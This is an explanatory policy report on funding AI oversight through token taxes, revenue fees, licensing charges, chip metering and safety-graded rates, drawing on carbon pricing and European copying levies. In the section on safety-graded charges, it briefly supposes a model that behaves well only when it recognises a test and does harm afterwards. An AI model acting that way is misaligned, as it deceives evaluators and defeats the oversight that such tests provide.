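All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration. The agency would make grants for jobs in 17 areas, including child care, housing and infrastructure, and up to 20 percent of the fund each year could pay for training. None of the revenue would go to AI safety. The $300 million in the example is about twice the Federation of American Scientists' highest estimate of the yearly cost of running an enlarged testing centre. If the companies covered had combined sales of $100 billion, a fee of less than 0.2 percent would cover that cost.

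A safety fund could copy the trust fund, but the link to unemployment would be harder to adapt. That link suits a jobs programme because revenue rises when more people need jobs. The obvious equivalent for safety would be a rate that rises with the number of serious incidents, but developers report those incidents themselves, and a higher rate would give them a reason to report fewer.

Economists have criticized taxes of this kind on several grounds. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that a token tax hits productive and wasteful use alike. It also argues that raising money and slowing AI down are conflicting goals, since a tax that sharply reduces use also brings in less money. This conflict matters less for a safety fee of a fraction of a percent.

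The Cato Institute (2026), criticising Senator Ron Wyden's plan for a tax on data centres, objects to taxing revenue instead of profit. Its model data centre has $220 million in revenue and a 15 percent profit margin. A 3 percent charge on revenue would be $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit, and a company with no profit would owe money too. Casar told the New York Times that profits might have nothing to do with AI, while AI sales grow as the problem grows. Casar's argument seems better for a safety charge, because a developer that loses money can do as much harm as a profitable one.

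### Fixed sums and percentages

Others have suggested rates without drafting a bill. In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial providers, according to Digital Today. The tax would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices. Cuban expected it to raise about $10 billion a year at first, which would require taxing at least 20 quadrillion tokens a year.

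In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests a 10 percent surcharge on token charges. He would hold the money until the needs of displaced workers are clearer. The rate is meant to match what employers pay in payroll tax, but the surcharge would raise less money if the tokens cost less than the wages they replace. If a company replaced a worker on $60,000 a year with $5,000 worth of tokens, the government would lose about $6,000 in payroll tax and collect $500 from the surcharge.

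*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has mentioned a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use. Cuban's tax on the law firm's 49-cent request would be at most 2.9 cents, Weinberg's 4.6 cents and Amodei's 1.5 cents.

That ranking holds only for an expensive model. A fixed fee per token raises the price of the cheapest models by the largest proportion, while a percentage fee raises every price by the same proportion. The table uses OpenAI's prices for output.

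| Model | Price per million output tokens | Added by a 50-cent charge | Added by a 10 percent charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $0.50 (100 percent) | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10.00 | $0.50 (5 percent) | $1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research | $25.00 | $0.50 (2 percent) | $2.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50.00 | $0.50 (1 percent) | $5.00 |

The gap is wider for input tokens. A million cached tokens cost one cent on GPT-6 Luna, so a 50-cent charge would make them 51 times as expensive. If the law firm sent its request to Luna, the tokens would cost less than half a cent, but the charge would still be 2.9 cents. A cost-conscious firm might then choose a stronger model than it needed, because the charge would shrink the relative difference in price. That is an odd result for a safety measure if the strongest models are also the most dangerous.

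As model prices fall, a fixed charge per token becomes a larger share of the price, while a percentage charge raises less money per token. OpenAI charges $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna and 50 cents for its successor. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would be 42 percent of the older price and 100 percent of the newer one, while a 10 percent charge would drop from 12 cents to 5. The same thing happens more slowly with expensive models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives an output price of $40 per million tokens, down from $50 for the previous version, so the 50-cent charge would rise from 1 percent to 1.25 percent of the price and the 10 percent charge would fall from $5 to $4.

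A fixed token tax can become lighter relative to the cost of a task when newer models need fewer tokens. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, overlooks this when it argues that such a tax must either become confiscatory as prices fall or lose its revenue if legislators keep cutting the rate to match. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two models that each solved about 27 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used only 5 million in December. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would have fallen from $21.50 to $2.50. The cost of the work fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so a percentage charge would also have fallen only threefold.

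Epoch AI estimates that, overall, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. Revenue from a fee then depends on how fast use grows. If token prices fell to a fifth in a year and people used three times as many tokens, revenue from a fixed charge per token would triple, assuming the charge itself didn't put buyers off, while revenue from a percentage of sales would fall by 40 percent. Neither would give an office the steady income it needs to pay salaries. Legislators could avoid the problem by fixing the total, as New York does, and using tokens or sales only to divide it among companies.

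A fixed sum also gives the companies more control over their own bills. Wamhoff and colleagues warn that Congress would be taxing a measurement that private companies define, and that the same prompt can produce different token counts in ChatGPT and Claude. According to The AI Daily Brief, token counts also vary by language, with Mandarin text taking two to three times as many as English and some less common languages 10 to 15 times as many. A percentage fee doesn't fix this, because a provider that bills by the token already charges those speakers more, and the tax rises with the bill.

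A percentage fee needs a price to apply to, and a lot of AI use has none. A free chatbot user brings in no token revenue, and neither does a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. On a $20 monthly subscription, a 10 percent fee is $2 however much the subscriber uses the model. A fee of 50 cents per million tokens would be 5 cents for a subscriber who used 100,000 tokens and $5 for one who used 10 million.

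### Charging for permission

A government could also charge for licences. It could collect a fee for each model it evaluates or allows onto the market, or sell the right to run chips for a limited amount of computing.

The United States government tests AI models voluntarily submitted by developers, and funds the testing with taxes rather than a fee. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

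A presidential order of 2 June explicitly stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this and other steps amount to a de facto licensing system. China openly reviews models before release, but Carvao notes in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that its system also serves censorship and industrial policy.

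A fee per evaluation would be easy to set from costs. If the enlarged American centre proposed by the Federation of American Scientists assessed 40 models a year, it would need between $1.7 million and $3.9 million for each. That would be a small expense for a company that spends $1 billion on a training run but too much for a university or a small start-up, so a flat fee would need exemptions or a sliding scale.

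Such a fee would not work with voluntary testing, because developers who volunteer now would have a reason to stop if it cost them $3.9 million each time. Testing would have to be compulsory, and the law would then have to define what counts as a new model. Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. OpenAI sells GPT-6 as Astra, Sol and Luna and offers a configuration of Astra for lawyers. If the fee applied to every version, developers would save up improvements and release them together, which might be good for safety because examiners would have fewer and larger changes to study. If it applied only to major versions, companies would classify most of their versions as minor.

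Metered chips are further from being built. In a design called offline licensing, a chip carries a counter in protected memory and a key for checking signatures. An authority issues a signed licence for one chip and a set amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and slows or stops when the allowance runs out, until its owner obtains another licence. The chip never has to connect to the internet. Charging for each licence would create a per-use fee on computing. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about twelve days. At $1 per licence, five million such chips running all year would raise about $158 million.

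Such a fee would cover training, research and privately run open-weight models, which a token tax does not cover. It would also fall on weather forecasts and any other work done on the same chips.

On-chip metering remains one of the least mature ideas in AI hardware governance, and the proposals are more detailed than anything yet built. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a processor on each device that would check every computation against a set of rules, which could include a licensing scheme. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without ruining the device, even by skilled physical tampering, and the authorities should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats offline licensing as a possibility for the future, behind simpler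 functions such as reporting a chip's location. Some existing chips have the secure memory and start-up checks that a version in firmware (the chip's built-in software) might use, but the memo's requirement for tamper resistance is much harder to meet that way.

The power to refuse a release has the greatest advantage over a fee when the fee would be too small to change the developer's decision. Suppose a developer expects $10 billion in sales and $2 billion in profit from a new model that will do $5 billion of harm to other people. A 3 percent fee on sales would take $300 million of the profit, and the developer would still release the model. The fee would have to exceed 20 percent of sales to stop the release, and the government would have to know that before it set the rate. An examiner with the power to refuse only has to judge that the harm is probably larger than the benefit. The examiner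 can also ask for a change, such as better safeguards, and then review the model again.

Mistakes do more harm under a licence than under a fee, however. A 3 percent fee on a harmless model raises its price slightly, while mistakenly refusing it a licence deprives everyone of it. Licensing also lets one official, or one president, decide whether a company can sell its model, and a company that has fallen out with the government may wait a long time for a decision.

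A licensed chip stops working if its licence isn't renewed, without the state having to act. If a company doesn't pay a tax, the state has to notice, send a bill and perhaps go to court while the machines keep running. But chips would also stop in a hospital or power company whose renewal was late, and every licensed chip in the country would stop if the office that signs the licences lost its keys or came under the control of someone who wanted to shut the chips off.

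## How closely each charge follows the harm

Chips, kilowatt-hours, tokens and revenue are easy to count, but none of them is a harm. Charging for one of them discourages harm only if the harm rises and falls with it. Economists have studied this problem mostly in pollution, and they have ways to estimate how much of the benefit of charging for a harm directly remains when a government charges for something related to it instead.

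### Pigou's rule

Pigou's rule is to charge, for each unit of an activity, the harm that one more unit does to other people:

t = MD(Q*)

Here t is the charge per unit and MD, the marginal damage, is the harm from one more unit. Q* is the amount of the activity at which the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, including the harm.

In a hypothetical market, companies sell AI answers in batches. Each batch costs $4 to produce and does $2 of harm to outsiders. Buyers would take 6,000 batches at $4 and 4,000 at $6. With no charge, companies sell 6,000. The last 2,000 are worth between $4 and $6 to their buyers but cost society $6 each. A charge of $2 per batch raises the price to $6 and eliminates those sales. The harm falls from $12,000 to $8,000, and the government collects $8,000.

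A flat bill for $8,000 would raise the same money, but it wouldn't change the cost of one more batch, so companies would still sell 6,000 batches and the harm would stay at $12,000.

The rule is hard for the government to apply because officials must know the harm per batch. But when that harm is steady, they don't need to know what each batch is worth, because buyers work that out when they see the price.

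### When nobody can meter the harm

When a harm is hard to measure, a government can charge for a proxy instead, meaning something easy to count. Cigarette taxes work this way. The harm from second-hand smoke depends on who is nearby and whether the smoker is indoors, but the tax on every packet is the same.

Car exhaust is the best-studied case, because measuring every car's emissions would be inaccurate and expensive. Fullerton and West (2002), in *Can Taxes on Cars and on Gasoline Mimic an Unavailable Tax*, worked out which substitutes would do as well as a tax on emissions. If all drivers were alike, a government could get the same result by taxing petrol and engine size at uniform rates and subsidising pollution-control equipment. Because drivers differ, uniform rates fall short. To match the emissions tax, a petrol tax would have to vary with the vehicle, or a vehicle tax with the miles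 driven.

The shortfall from taxing rough proxies for harm can be moderate. *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution* (Fullerton and West, 2010) matched 1,261 people and their cars to Californian data on emissions per mile. The best uniform taxes on petrol, engine size and age of car achieved 71 percent of the gain from an ideal emissions tax, and a petrol tax alone achieved 62 percent.

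Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018) offer a more general test in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*. They use R², a statistic between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the variation in one quantity goes along with variation in another. Under certain conditions, the R² between the true harm and the thing taxed equals the share of the ideal tax's gain that the imperfect tax can achieve. These conditions include that close substitutes don't tend to have similar errors in their tax rates, and that the harm per unit stays the same whatever the tax.

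The method gave very different results for two faults in American fuel-economy rules. The rules rely on laboratory ratings, and an older test procedure produced noisier ratings than a newer one. Basing the rules on the older ratings still kept more than 95 percent of the possible gain. But the rules also leave out how far each model travels before its owner scraps it, which can differ greatly between cars with the same rating. Leaving out mileage kept only a quarter to a third of the gain. Random errors in a measure do little damage compared with leaving out something that matters. A chip levy has the second fault, because it doesn't depend on how long a chip runs or what it runs.

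A simplified case shows how much the spread of harm matters. Suppose buyers of every unit cut back equally when the price rises, and the government can set only one rate. The best rate is then the average harm per unit, and it achieves this share of the ideal gain:

Share = (average harm)² / average of (harm²)

If harm per unit typically differs from the average by 5 percent, the single rate achieves more than 99 percent of the ideal gain. If one unit in a hundred does all the harm, it achieves 1 percent. Most of the charge then falls on people doing no harm, and the few who do harm pay a hundredth of what they should.

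### Carbon pricing, where the proxy is good

Fuel is a nearly perfect proxy for carbon dioxide because burning it turns almost all of its carbon into the gas, about 3.7 tonnes for each tonne of carbon, whatever the engine. A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage to the climate wherever it is released, whereas the harm from sulphur dioxide depends on the wind and on how many people live nearby. A government can therefore tax fuel at a few refineries and coal importers instead of taxing emissions from millions of exhaust pipes. The main exception is a plant that captures its carbon, which would need a refund.

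The European Union's Emissions Trading System charges closer to the point of harm. It covers more than 12,000 power and manufacturing plants, whose owners must hand over a permit for each tonne they emit. Owners can buy and sell permits, and the total number is limited.

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, pooled the evidence on whether carbon prices cut emissions. They screened 16,748 studies and kept 80, covering 21 schemes, that compared emissions after a carbon price with an estimate of what they would have been without it. The average cut was 10.4 percent, or 6.8 percent after correcting for journals' tendency to publish significant results. The estimate for the EU system was 7.3 percent, with a margin of error from 4.0 to 10.5 percent. It was 5.4 percent for British Columbia's carbon tax and 13.1 percent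 for China's regional pilot schemes. Neither the price level nor the choice between a tax and a trading scheme explained why some schemes cut emissions more than others.

In *The Power of Carbon Pricing*, Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) dispute the strength of this evidence. The original team had checked separately for studies with weak designs and for studies too small or noisy to detect a real effect. Piseddu and colleagues applied both checks at once, and judged each scheme against its own average effect instead of the overall one. Only 91 of the 483 estimates passed. Those estimates showed a clear cut in emissions for nine schemes, eight of them in China and one in the north-eastern United States, where cheap shale gas arrived at about the same time as the scheme.

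The median price was $12 a tonne, and the critics say most prices were too low for their effect to stand out from everything else that moves emissions. They add that the same noise makes it impossible to conclude that carbon pricing doesn't work. They seem right that the average effect is too uncertain to quote to the decimal point.

Studies of individual companies are better evidence than national totals. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) calculated French manufacturers' emissions from their fuel records, which is possible only because fuel use is such a good proxy for emissions. They matched companies in the EU system with similar ones outside it and compared how each group changed. The regulated companies cut emissions by 14 percent more in 2005–2007 and 16 percent more in 2008–2012, with no detectable fall in output or jobs. These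 companies mainly invested in cleaner equipment, and the researchers found no sign that emissions had moved elsewhere. Similar studies found cuts in Norway but not in Germany.

Power stations seem to have responded later. Eslahi, Creti and Sanin (2025), in *Mission Accomplished?*, had no comparable power stations outside the system, so they trained a statistical model on demand, weather, fuel prices and other influences to predict what emissions would have been without the system. Across 24 countries, they found significant cuts in the second and third phases, from 2008 onwards, but not in the first.

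The total fall in emissions is much larger, at about half since 2005 in the sectors covered, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. That figure also reflects a deep recession, changes in industry and other climate policies, so it doesn't measure the effect of the price. Permits now cost far more than the roughly $20 a tonne they averaged in the pooled studies. In April 2026 they traded at about €73, according to S&P Global's *European carbon prices hover near Eur73/mt as policy jitters ease*.

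A small charge on an almost perfect proxy for the harm produced cuts of only perhaps 5 to 15 percent, so a small charge on a poor proxy should produce much smaller ones.

### Setting a price or setting a quantity

A government can tax an activity and let companies decide how much of it to do, or cap the total and let the price of permits adjust. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed how to tell which works better when officials are unsure what cutting back will cost.

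Suppose developers plan ten very large training runs next year. Officials believe the runs are worth $100 million, $200 million and so on up to $1 billion to the developers, and they want to stop five. Either a charge of $550 million per run or an auction of five permits would do that. If each run turns out to be worth $300 million more than officials thought, eight runs go ahead under the charge. The auction still allows only five, but the permit price rises to between $800 million and $900 million.

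Which mistake is worse depends on how the harm builds up. If every run does $550 million of expected harm, then eight runs is the right number. The permits would block three runs worth $600 million, $700 million and $800 million, a loss of $450 million after subtracting the harm. But if a sixth run would take the industry past some danger point, after which the harm jumps, five permits are much safer than a charge. Weitzman's formula covers the cases in between:

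Δ = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

When officials are unsure how much cutting back will cost, a charge works better on average than a limit if the cost of each further cut rises more steeply than its benefit falls. Climate change mostly fits that description, because one year's emissions add little to the gas already in the air, so the harm per tonne barely changes.

When regulators set a limit on quantity, the price of permits can vary erratically. Colmer and colleagues recount that EU emissions permits rose above €30 in the system's first phase, lost half their value in April 2006 when it emerged that the limit was too loose, and were almost worthless by the end of 2007. An inspection office funded by sales of such permits would have run out of money. New York's assessment on AI developers avoids this problem by fixing the total sum to collect rather than a price or a quantity.

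Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable permits for AI. Their aims are to save energy and to help smaller companies compete, and safety is a side issue. Companies above a certain size would receive free allowances each year for the power they use to run models for customers, and could sell or save what they didn't need. Each company's allowance would be:

A = O × B × C

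O is the number of computing operations the company performs, and B is a benchmark for the power an operation should need. C is an adjustment, usually 1, that the authority could lower for companies that break the rules. A company more efficient than the benchmark would have allowances left to sell.

In one model, a company gains less from each extra operation as it uses more, while the cost per operation stays constant. Without permits it uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations, where a is the running cost of an operation and k sets how fast the gains diminish. With permits at price p per operation, it uses (k/(a+p))^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1 and both a and p are 0.01, permits reduce use from 10 units to about 7.

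That result doesn't depend on the number of free permits. A company that uses a permit it already holds gives up the money it could have made by selling it, so free permits make the company richer without changing how much it computes. A fixed fee makes it poorer, also without changing how much it computes. Colmer and colleagues treat the EU's free permits the same way.

The model holds each company's allowance constant, but the formula makes it grow with O. A company that performs more operations would get more permits, which cancels much of the reason to perform fewer. The remaining incentive is to use less power per operation, so total use could keep rising. Bornstein and Bedi also exclude training because they think limiting it would damage research. Their permits, like a token tax, would therefore not cover the development of new models.

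### What each AI harm grows with

The harms from data centres come closest to the carbon case. Electricity and water use grow with computing, and utilities already meter both. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

The right base for a charge depends on which harm the government has in mind. In Ohio a utility told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Some of that pressure comes from capacity that data centres reserve but may not use, since the utility must still build it and may recover the cost from everyone. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. A tax on reserved capacity would encourage companies to forecast their needs honestly, while a tax on electricity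 used would encourage them to save power. Both taxes would treat a site that runs on wind the same as one that runs on gas, which matters if the harm is air pollution.

It's possible to estimate roughly how much to charge per token for the pollution AI causes. Bornstein and Bedi put an average request at 750 tokens, counting question and answer, and cite estimates of 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours for answering one. They also cite a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover data centres' carbon emissions and air pollution. Together, these figures give a charge of about 2 cents per million tokens. Long reasoning and larger models use more electricity, so a charge on metered electricity would be more accurate than one on tokens.

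Harm from misuse depends only partly on how much a model is used. More users means more people trying to abuse it, but the harm also depends on who they are and whether the model helps them. Suppose a fraudster uses 100,000 tokens to write messages that cheat victims out of $50,000. That is $500,000 of harm per million tokens. A lawyer who uses the same number of tokens to check a contract does no harm beyond that of the electricity used. A fee of 1.5 cents per million tokens would charge each of them 0.15 cents. No single rate could match the harm in both cases, and a fee would drive away nearly everyone else long before it was high enough to stop the fraudster.

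The fee also gives the provider almost no reason to improve its safeguards, because if its model refuses the fraudster, the provider saves only a fraction of a cent in fees.

Catastrophic risk can depend little on sales. A developer might train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and then have it stolen before selling any tokens. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, the risk depends on the decision to publish, which it can't reverse, and most of the later use happens on machines it doesn't control. Some catastrophic risk does grow with use, for instance when companies put more AI agents in charge of important systems. But a charge on tokens sold would miss the risk that comes from training, theft and publication.

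Some harms are poor candidates for any charge because they violate people's rights, and a company that pays for each violation has still committed it. Faivre and Cen put privacy loss and discrimination in this group.

### Three companies and one budget

Suppose a country needs $150 million a year for AI oversight and safety research, and three companies must pay it. Company A has 2 million chips and sells 9,000 trillion tokens a year. Company B has 300,000 chips and sells 900 trillion. Company C has 100,000 chips and publishes an open-weight model, so it sells no tokens.

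| Company | Chips | Tokens sold (trillions) | Chip levy | Token fee | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000,000 | 9,000 | $125 million | $136.4 million | $50 million |
| B | 300,000 | 900 | $18.75 million | $13.6 million | $50 million |
| C | 100,000 | 0 | $6.25 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Rate | | | $62.50 per chip | about 1.5 cents per million tokens | |

The chip levy and the token fee divide the bill similarly because A has by far the largest share of both chips and tokens. The two charges differ mainly in what each company could do to pay less.

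Under the chip levy, a company pays the same for each chip however heavily the chip is used. The levy is $62.50, about 0.2 percent of the price of a $30,000 chip, so nobody would buy noticeably fewer. Under the token fee, A and B pay a little more for each answer they sell but nothing for training. The fee is 3 percent of the output price of the cheapest model OpenAI lists and 0.03 percent of the price of GPT-6 Astra. With equal shares, each company pays a lump sum, which comes to $500 per chip for C and $25 per chip for A. That difference might make C close, or might have kept it from starting.

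The incentives are weaker still if the government recalculates the rate every year to keep the total at $150 million. When A installs one more chip, its share of the chips goes up, but the rate falls slightly for everyone, and A owns five-sixths of the chips the lower rate applies to. A's bill therefore rises by about $10 instead of $62.50, while C's would rise by about $60 for one more chip. The gap is wider with tokens, because A sells 91 percent of them. An extra million tokens would cost A about 0.14 cents and B about 1.4 cents. A fixed budget therefore gives the weakest incentive to the company with the most activity. A fixed rate would charge every company the same for each extra chip or token, but revenue would vary.

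Suppose that publishing C's model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. C pays $6.25 million under the chip levy, nothing under the token fee and $50 million under equal shares. The equal share is closest to the expected harm, but only by coincidence, since C would owe the same if it kept the model private. None of the three charges affects C's decision to publish. If A then hosts C's model and sells access to it, A pays the token fee on that use, although C made the decision to publish.

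### Charges that vary with tested safety

The government could improve a poor proxy for harm by varying the rate according to what it knows about each model. Developers would pay less per token or per release for safer models, so they could cut their bills by making models safer as well as by selling less.

In *Racing to Safety*, law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose something similar through the tax code. They say AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They want a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and a rule that takes back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety work. They prefer credits because they can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, which matters to a government that sees itself in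 a race with China.

An earlier draft included tax penalties that would rise for developers who failed to comply, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) compares the consumer credit to tax breaks for energy-efficient goods, with a certificate to show that a product is reliable and safe.

A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes by a share of what it spends on approved work. Several leading developers owe no income tax, so a credit is worth little to them unless the government pays it in cash or lets them save it for later. A credit also rewards spending, which is another proxy. A developer could relabel ordinary engineering as safety research, which Arbel calls "safety-washing". Arbel responds that the tax authority already judges claims for research credits, and could demand detailed documents and use the industry's own benchmarks.

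ARI (2025) suggested a credit with an even looser link to results. To qualify, a company would have to publish and maintain a safety policy covering matters such as risk assessment, security, incident response and human oversight. Two companies with equally good policies would get the same treatment even if one's models were far more dangerous.

A rate set by tests of the model would follow the harm more closely. In a version of the earlier example, companies A and B alone share the $150 million through a token fee, and testers send both models the same set of harmful requests. A's model helps with 0.5 percent of them and B's with 5 percent, so the government charges B ten times as much per token. Because B sells a tenth as many tokens, each company owes $75 million. If B brought its failure rate down to A's, its bill would fall to $13.6 million. B would save more than $61 million a year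 by improving its safeguards, which would not lower its bill under a plain token fee.

A's bill would rise by the same amount, so A would have a strong reason to challenge B's results. The tests would have to hold up to such challenges, which makes them harder to design than tests meant only to inform the public.

The scores would have to measure how much safer A's model is than B's, not just which is safer. Charging B ten times as much assumes its model does ten times the harm, and a model that helps with many petty frauds may be less dangerous than one that helps once with a pathogen. The tests would also have to cover the model as people use it, with its tools connected and its latest update installed. For an open-weight model, testers would have to find out what it does after someone has deliberately removed its safeguards.

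The research on fuel economy suggests that a noisy but fair test would probably lose little of the benefit, and officials could average several runs. A test that leaves out an important danger could lose most of it, as the rules that ignored mileage did. Deliberate gaming is worse than either, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would earn its developer the low rate and do its harm afterwards.

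Rare failures are hard to measure. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, testers need about 3 million attempts without a failure. They can do this for automated tests of short answers, but not for week-long tasks by AI agents. For disasters that have never happened, there is no record to check test scores against.

Small differences in score may not deserve a reward. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) uses a theoretical model to study subsidies to competing developers. Subsidising a developer that was much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improved safety, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more so could often be harmful. A discount for a slightly better score is a subsidy of the second kind. Although the result is theoretical, it favours a few wide score bands over a finely graded scale.

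Bornstein and Bedi mention an alternative in which a developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety issues. This needs no test beforehand because the charge depends on harm that has happened, but someone must still decide what counts as a safety issue and which model caused it. Company C could put down $100 million before publishing its model. If the model did serious damage, the company would lose that deposit but nothing more, even if the damage came to $1 trillion.

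## Levies on blank media and copying devices

Since the 1960s, European governments have charged levies on the machines and tapes that people use to copy songs at home, because they could not count the copies. A chip levy would work in much the same way, and most of the problems it would face have already come up with levies on tape recorders, printers and phones.

### Why Germany charged for tape recorders

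By the 1950s many West German households could afford a tape recorder. In 1955 West Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that taping protected music at home required the composer's permission. But GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers, had no way of knowing who was taping, so it wanted dealers to take buyers' details from their identity cards. The court refused in 1964 because GEMA could have used the names only by checking what people did in their homes. The court raised the possibility that manufacturers could pay instead.

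The German legislature took up that idea in the Copyright Act of 1965. The Act let people copy music for private use without permission, and in return it required the makers of recorders to pay rightholders up to 5 percent of their income from selling the machines. In 1985 Germany added a charge on blank tapes.

Other countries followed. By 2024, 22 EU countries had levies on copying equipment, and Europeans paid more than €1 billion a year, according to *The 60-Year Copyright Levies Saga* (2024), a call for reform by the technology trade association DigitalEurope. The levies compensate rightholders for legal copying, such as moving a song from a CD to a phone, but not for piracy.

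Legislators wanted these levies to pay composers. Unlike Pigou's tax, the levies weren't meant to discourage the activity being charged for, and legislators didn't mind how much people copied. A flat charge suits that purpose, since someone who has bought a tape can record over it a hundred times without paying more.

### From the importer to the songwriter

In France, a commission sets the levy. Half of its members represent rightholders, a quarter manufacturers and importers, and a quarter consumers. The commission orders surveys of what people copy onto each kind of device and fixes an amount that depends on storage capacity. For a smartphone, the levy can be €14.

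If a company imports 100,000 phones at that rate, it reports the number to Copie France, the body that collects the levy, and pays €1.4 million. French law reserves a quarter of this, €350,000, for cultural projects such as festivals and training. The other €1.05 million goes to rightholders and is divided among music, film, books and images according to the surveys. If music gets 40 percent, that is €420,000. By law, half goes to songwriters and composers (€210,000), a quarter to performers and a quarter to record producers (€105,000 each). Their collecting societies then divide each sum among their members, mostly using data on what people buy, stream and hear on the radio. The societies deduct their costs along the way.

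Nobody in this chain knows what any buyer copied, so someone who copies nothing pays the same €14 as someone who copies thousands of songs. A songwriter whose fans copy a lot, but whose songs radio stations rarely play, gets too little.

### One fee for every song

Music societies had already accepted a similar arrangement with broadcasters. Under a blanket licence, a broadcaster pays one fee, either a fixed sum or a share of its revenue, and can play any song in a society's catalogue as often as it likes. Under a per-programme licence, it pays only for programmes that contain the society's music. A broadcaster can also negotiate with the owner of each song it wants to use.

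Suppose a station makes 1,000 programmes a year and can buy either a blanket licence for $1 million or a per-programme licence. The per-programme licence costs $2,500 for each programme that contains music, plus $200 for each of the 1,000 programmes to check what was played. If 250 programmes contain music, the station pays $625,000 in fees and $200,000 for checking, which is $175,000 less than the blanket licence. If 400 programmes contain music, the total is $1.2 million, and the blanket licence is cheaper. The station can only make this choice if someone keeps accurate records of the music it plays.

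The American television network CBS challenged the blanket licence in court. It wanted to pay only for the music it used, and argued that two societies, ASCAP and BMI, were fixing prices by selling the work of thousands of competing songwriters for a single fee. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that the licence was not automatically illegal. It reasoned that thousands of separate negotiations would be impractical, and that a licence for the whole catalogue was to some extent a different product from a licence for one song. An appeals court upheld the licence the next year because CBS could have negotiated directly with the songwriters.

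Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that a network's fee stayed the same whether it used a lot of music or a little, so it had no financial reason to use less or choose cheaper songs. For music, that is partly an advantage, because playing a song once more costs the songwriter nothing and listeners may enjoy it, but the advantage disappears when each extra use does harm.

### Businesses that copied nothing

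A 2001 EU directive lets member states allow private copying if rightholders receive "fair compensation". In Spain, the collecting society SGAE claimed about €16,800 in levies from Padawan, a shop that sold blank discs and MP3 players. Some of its customers were businesses that used the discs for their own files.

In 2010, the EU's Court of Justice held that the levy had to be based on the harm that private copying does to rightholders. A government could presume that people who buy a device for private use copy with it, so nobody had to prove that a particular customer had copied a song. But it could not apply the levy indiscriminately to equipment clearly meant for other uses, such as discs sold to companies.

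Later rulings addressed the problem that importers often don't know who will buy their products. A country may charge the levy on all products at the border if it gives business buyers a refund that is effective and not too hard to obtain. The court found in 2016 that Italy's system did not meet this standard, partly because only the final buyer could claim a refund.

Few businesses get their money back. French businesses recovered 0.7 percent in 2020, according to DigitalEurope, which is inconsistent about whether this is a share of the refunds they were owed or of all the money collected. If it is a share of the refunds owed, businesses that bought 20,000 of the 100,000 phones in the example would be owed €280,000 and would receive less than €2,000. The rate was 2.8 percent in Belgium, 4 percent in Italy and 18 percent in Spain. Spain also lets businesses apply for an exemption certificate,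 but only 740 had obtained one in about six years.

A self-employed designer may reasonably decide that reclaiming €14 isn't worth filling in a form. Larger companies also fail to claim, though they have more to recover. DigitalEurope estimates that equipping a French company of 249 people costs €3,816 in levies. It blames cumbersome procedures for the unclaimed refunds and adds that most consumers don't know the levies exist. Some countries, including Poland and Greece, offer businesses no refund or exemption.

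### Paying twice, or for nothing

Many people who used to copy CDs now pay rightholders through a streaming subscription, but they still pay the levy when they buy a phone. A government survey in Finland found that private copying fell by about two-thirds between 2012 and 2023. Meanwhile, other countries have extended their levies to more products. Austria added virtual reality glasses and toys with built-in memory, and France and the Netherlands charge for refurbished devices even if the first buyer already paid the levy. Collecting societies have also asked for levies on cloud storage, which German courts have rejected. They want the levies to cover songs and films that subscribers download from streaming services too, but Dutch courts have ruled against this.

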